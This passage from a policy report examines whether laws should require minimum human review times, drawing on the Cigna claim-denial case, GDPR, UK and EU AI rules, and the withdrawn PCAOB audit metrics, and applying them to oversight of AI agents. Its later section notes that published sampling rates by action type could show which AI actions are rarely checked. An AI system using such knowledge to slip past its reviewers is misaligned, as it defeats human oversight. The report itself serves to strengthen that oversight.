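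The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the patients could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to pay. A denial can therefore be correct even if nobody reviewed it. Wrong denials can also go unnoticed, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test and won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor judged it necessary.

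The case had not reached trial when the two sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed schedule, the two sides would argue until March 2027 about whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

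A lawsuit over Cigna's other reviews would be harder to decide on review time alone. A later ProPublica report, reposted by PNHP, describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Some medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, and a doctor could read something in that time. To judge whether four minutes was enough, a court would need to know what the files contained, what the doctors looked at and how often they were wrong.

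### What "meaningful" involvement requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses the reviewer's role in Article 22. The article gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, and allows some exceptions. Most actions by a coding agent, such as editing a file, fall outside it.

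A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who signs whatever the software recommends. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities call for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's highest court applied the rule to a German credit agency, SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

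Under provisions of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act sets no minimum review time, but it lets ministers make regulations describing what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could set a minimum time for some kinds of decision without passing a new Act.

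In its guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high approval rate could therefore prompt questions, although reviewers of a reliable system will also agree with it most of the time.

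Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. The article was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the date for a particular system may have changed.

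None of the three laws sets a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a sampling rate. The closest they come is a rule in Article 14 on the number of reviewers. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

### Arguments over a legal minimum

A minimum review time would be easy to enforce. An inspector could compare a company's logs with the legal minimum, without years of argument over what "meaningful" review means. It would also protect careful companies from cheaper rivals. Pressler and Pressler described debt collection as a competitive business and called its own standardised process its "secret sauce". Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at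 four minutes each would have taken about four years of full-time work. An insurer that paid for those hours would have much higher costs than one that did not, unless the law required both to pay.

A minimum review time is hard to set. Thirty seconds is more than anyone needs for a harmless file search and far too little for a change of 1,325 lines. A few seconds may be enough when an engineer re-approves a pull request that has not changed.

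A single minimum can also take time away from the items that need it most. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 600 easy decisions and 40 hard ones:

| | Time on each easy decision | Time left for each hard decision |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 12 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Minimum of 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 4.5 minutes |

The reviewer complies with the rule by halving the time for each hard decision. The company could avoid this by hiring more people, but that can be expensive. In the running example, reviewing each of 10,000 actions for 30 seconds would take 83 hours a day, more than twice the 40 hours available. Bundling actions into scripts would cost much less than hiring.

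A minimum review time might not improve the review, either. In the baggage-screening experiments, making people respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. A reviewer can also wait for the timer to run out and click "approve" without examining the action, and the company could still cite its compliance with the minimum as evidence of careful review.

A more flexible rule would use short times only as a warning. If a reviewer decided faster than anyone could read the material, the law could presume that no review took place unless the company proved otherwise, for example by showing that the reviewer had already read the whole session. Longer times would not create a presumption in the company's favour, and the company would still need other evidence, such as the share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

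### Audit hours and what they reveal

Financial auditing has gone further than most fields in measuring time. South Korea comes close to setting a legal minimum. Under a 2018 reform, its accountants' institute publishes standard hours for company audits. Standard hours suit an audit better than a single agent action because an audit is a large piece of work and regulators can adjust the hours for the size and type of company.

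There is some evidence that the hours spent on review matter. *Audit Effort and Earnings Management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) studied 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, companies were more likely to adjust their accounts upwards, including to avoid reporting a loss. This is a correlation, and it may arise because companies that wanted flattering accounts chose auditors who worked less.

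The US audit regulator tried disclosure instead of a minimum. On 21 November 2024, it adopted the rules in PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), which would have required firms that audit larger listed companies to publish figures in eight areas. Most covered both the firm as a whole and each audit. Three of the areas measured working time:

| Area | What firms would have reported | What an unusual figure might mean |
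|---|---|---|
| Partner and manager involvement | Senior staff's hours relative to junior staff's | A high figure could reflect a complex audit or unexpected problems |
| Workload | Senior staff's average weekly hours on all their work, for each quarter | A heavy workload could raise doubts about quality |
| Allocation of audit hours | Shares of the work done before and after the company's year-end | A low share before year-end could mean poor planning, or a business that is hard to audit early |

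None of these figures shows how long an auditor spent on a particular risk. The original proposal included hours by risk area, the closest equivalent to reporting attention separately for each level of severity. The PCAOB dropped that measure after receiving comments, some of which pointed out that assigning hours to particular parts of an audit is subjective.

The PCAOB argued for disclosure because investors cannot observe an audit. Large firms already published some figures, but they used different definitions and could stop publishing them at any time. With common definitions, investors could see which audits were outliers. The PCAOB acknowledged that nobody can directly measure an auditor's care or scepticism. It avoided the term "audit quality indicators" so that readers would not assume the figures measured quality.

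Audit firms objected mainly to publishing figures for individual audits. They argued that audits differ too much to compare, and that only a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its auditor, knows enough to interpret the numbers. PricewaterhouseCoopers told the PCAOB that it might attach a note to every firm-level metric that the metric did not necessarily indicate quality. *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm and Engagement-Level Metrics Disclosures* (Hee, 2025) also lists high costs and possible harm to smaller firms among the concerns. The PCAOB answered that investors routinely use business figures that are not perfectly comparable, and that firms already collected much of the data.

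The rules needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The audit firms' trade group, CAQ (2025), urged the SEC to reject them as contrary to the public interest. The PCAOB withdrew them on 11 February 2025, a month before the SEC's deadline for a decision, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the PCAOB did so to ensure that the SEC's new leadership would support any final version. The project stayed on the PCAOB's agenda at the time, but a founding board member told Thomson Reuters that it was "almost certainly dead".

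Nobody knows whether the metrics would have improved audits, because they were withdrawn. The withdrawal shows how strongly an industry may resist publishing figures about individual jobs, even when no minimum is required and firms already record most of the hours.

### Confidential reporting by AI companies

AI companies could make the same objections to publishing attention per action. Their agents do different work, and a low figure might reflect harmless actions or better software checks. The companies could instead report to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could ask for the underlying logs, check the definitions and compare each company's figures with its own earlier ones, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies.

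Confidentiality would also protect information that is risky to publish, such as a table of sampling rates by type of action, which an attacker could use to find the actions people rarely check. Confidentiality could encourage honest testing too. A company that plants difficult errors and reports a 40% detection rate looks worse to the public than a rival that plants easy ones and reports 90%, but a regulator can examine the planted errors to see how difficult they were.

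Confidential reports would require outsiders to trust the regulator. Researchers were able to discover that platforms' Digital Services Act reports did not match their database records because both were public. Customers choosing between agents would also learn nothing from confidential reports, and a regulator with few staff might file them unread.

The two approaches can be combined. A company could publish its review hours, number of actions and detection rates for each level of severity, and give the regulator the logs, the planted errors and the sampling rates for specific types of action. It could report serious failures separately and promptly. A companion PCAOB rule, withdrawn on the same day as the metrics rule, would have required audit firms to report important events in confidence, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics and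 Firm Reporting* (2025). For an AI company, such an event might be an irreversible action that caused serious harm after a reviewer approved it. The report could include how long the reviewer spent on the action and what the approval prompt showed.
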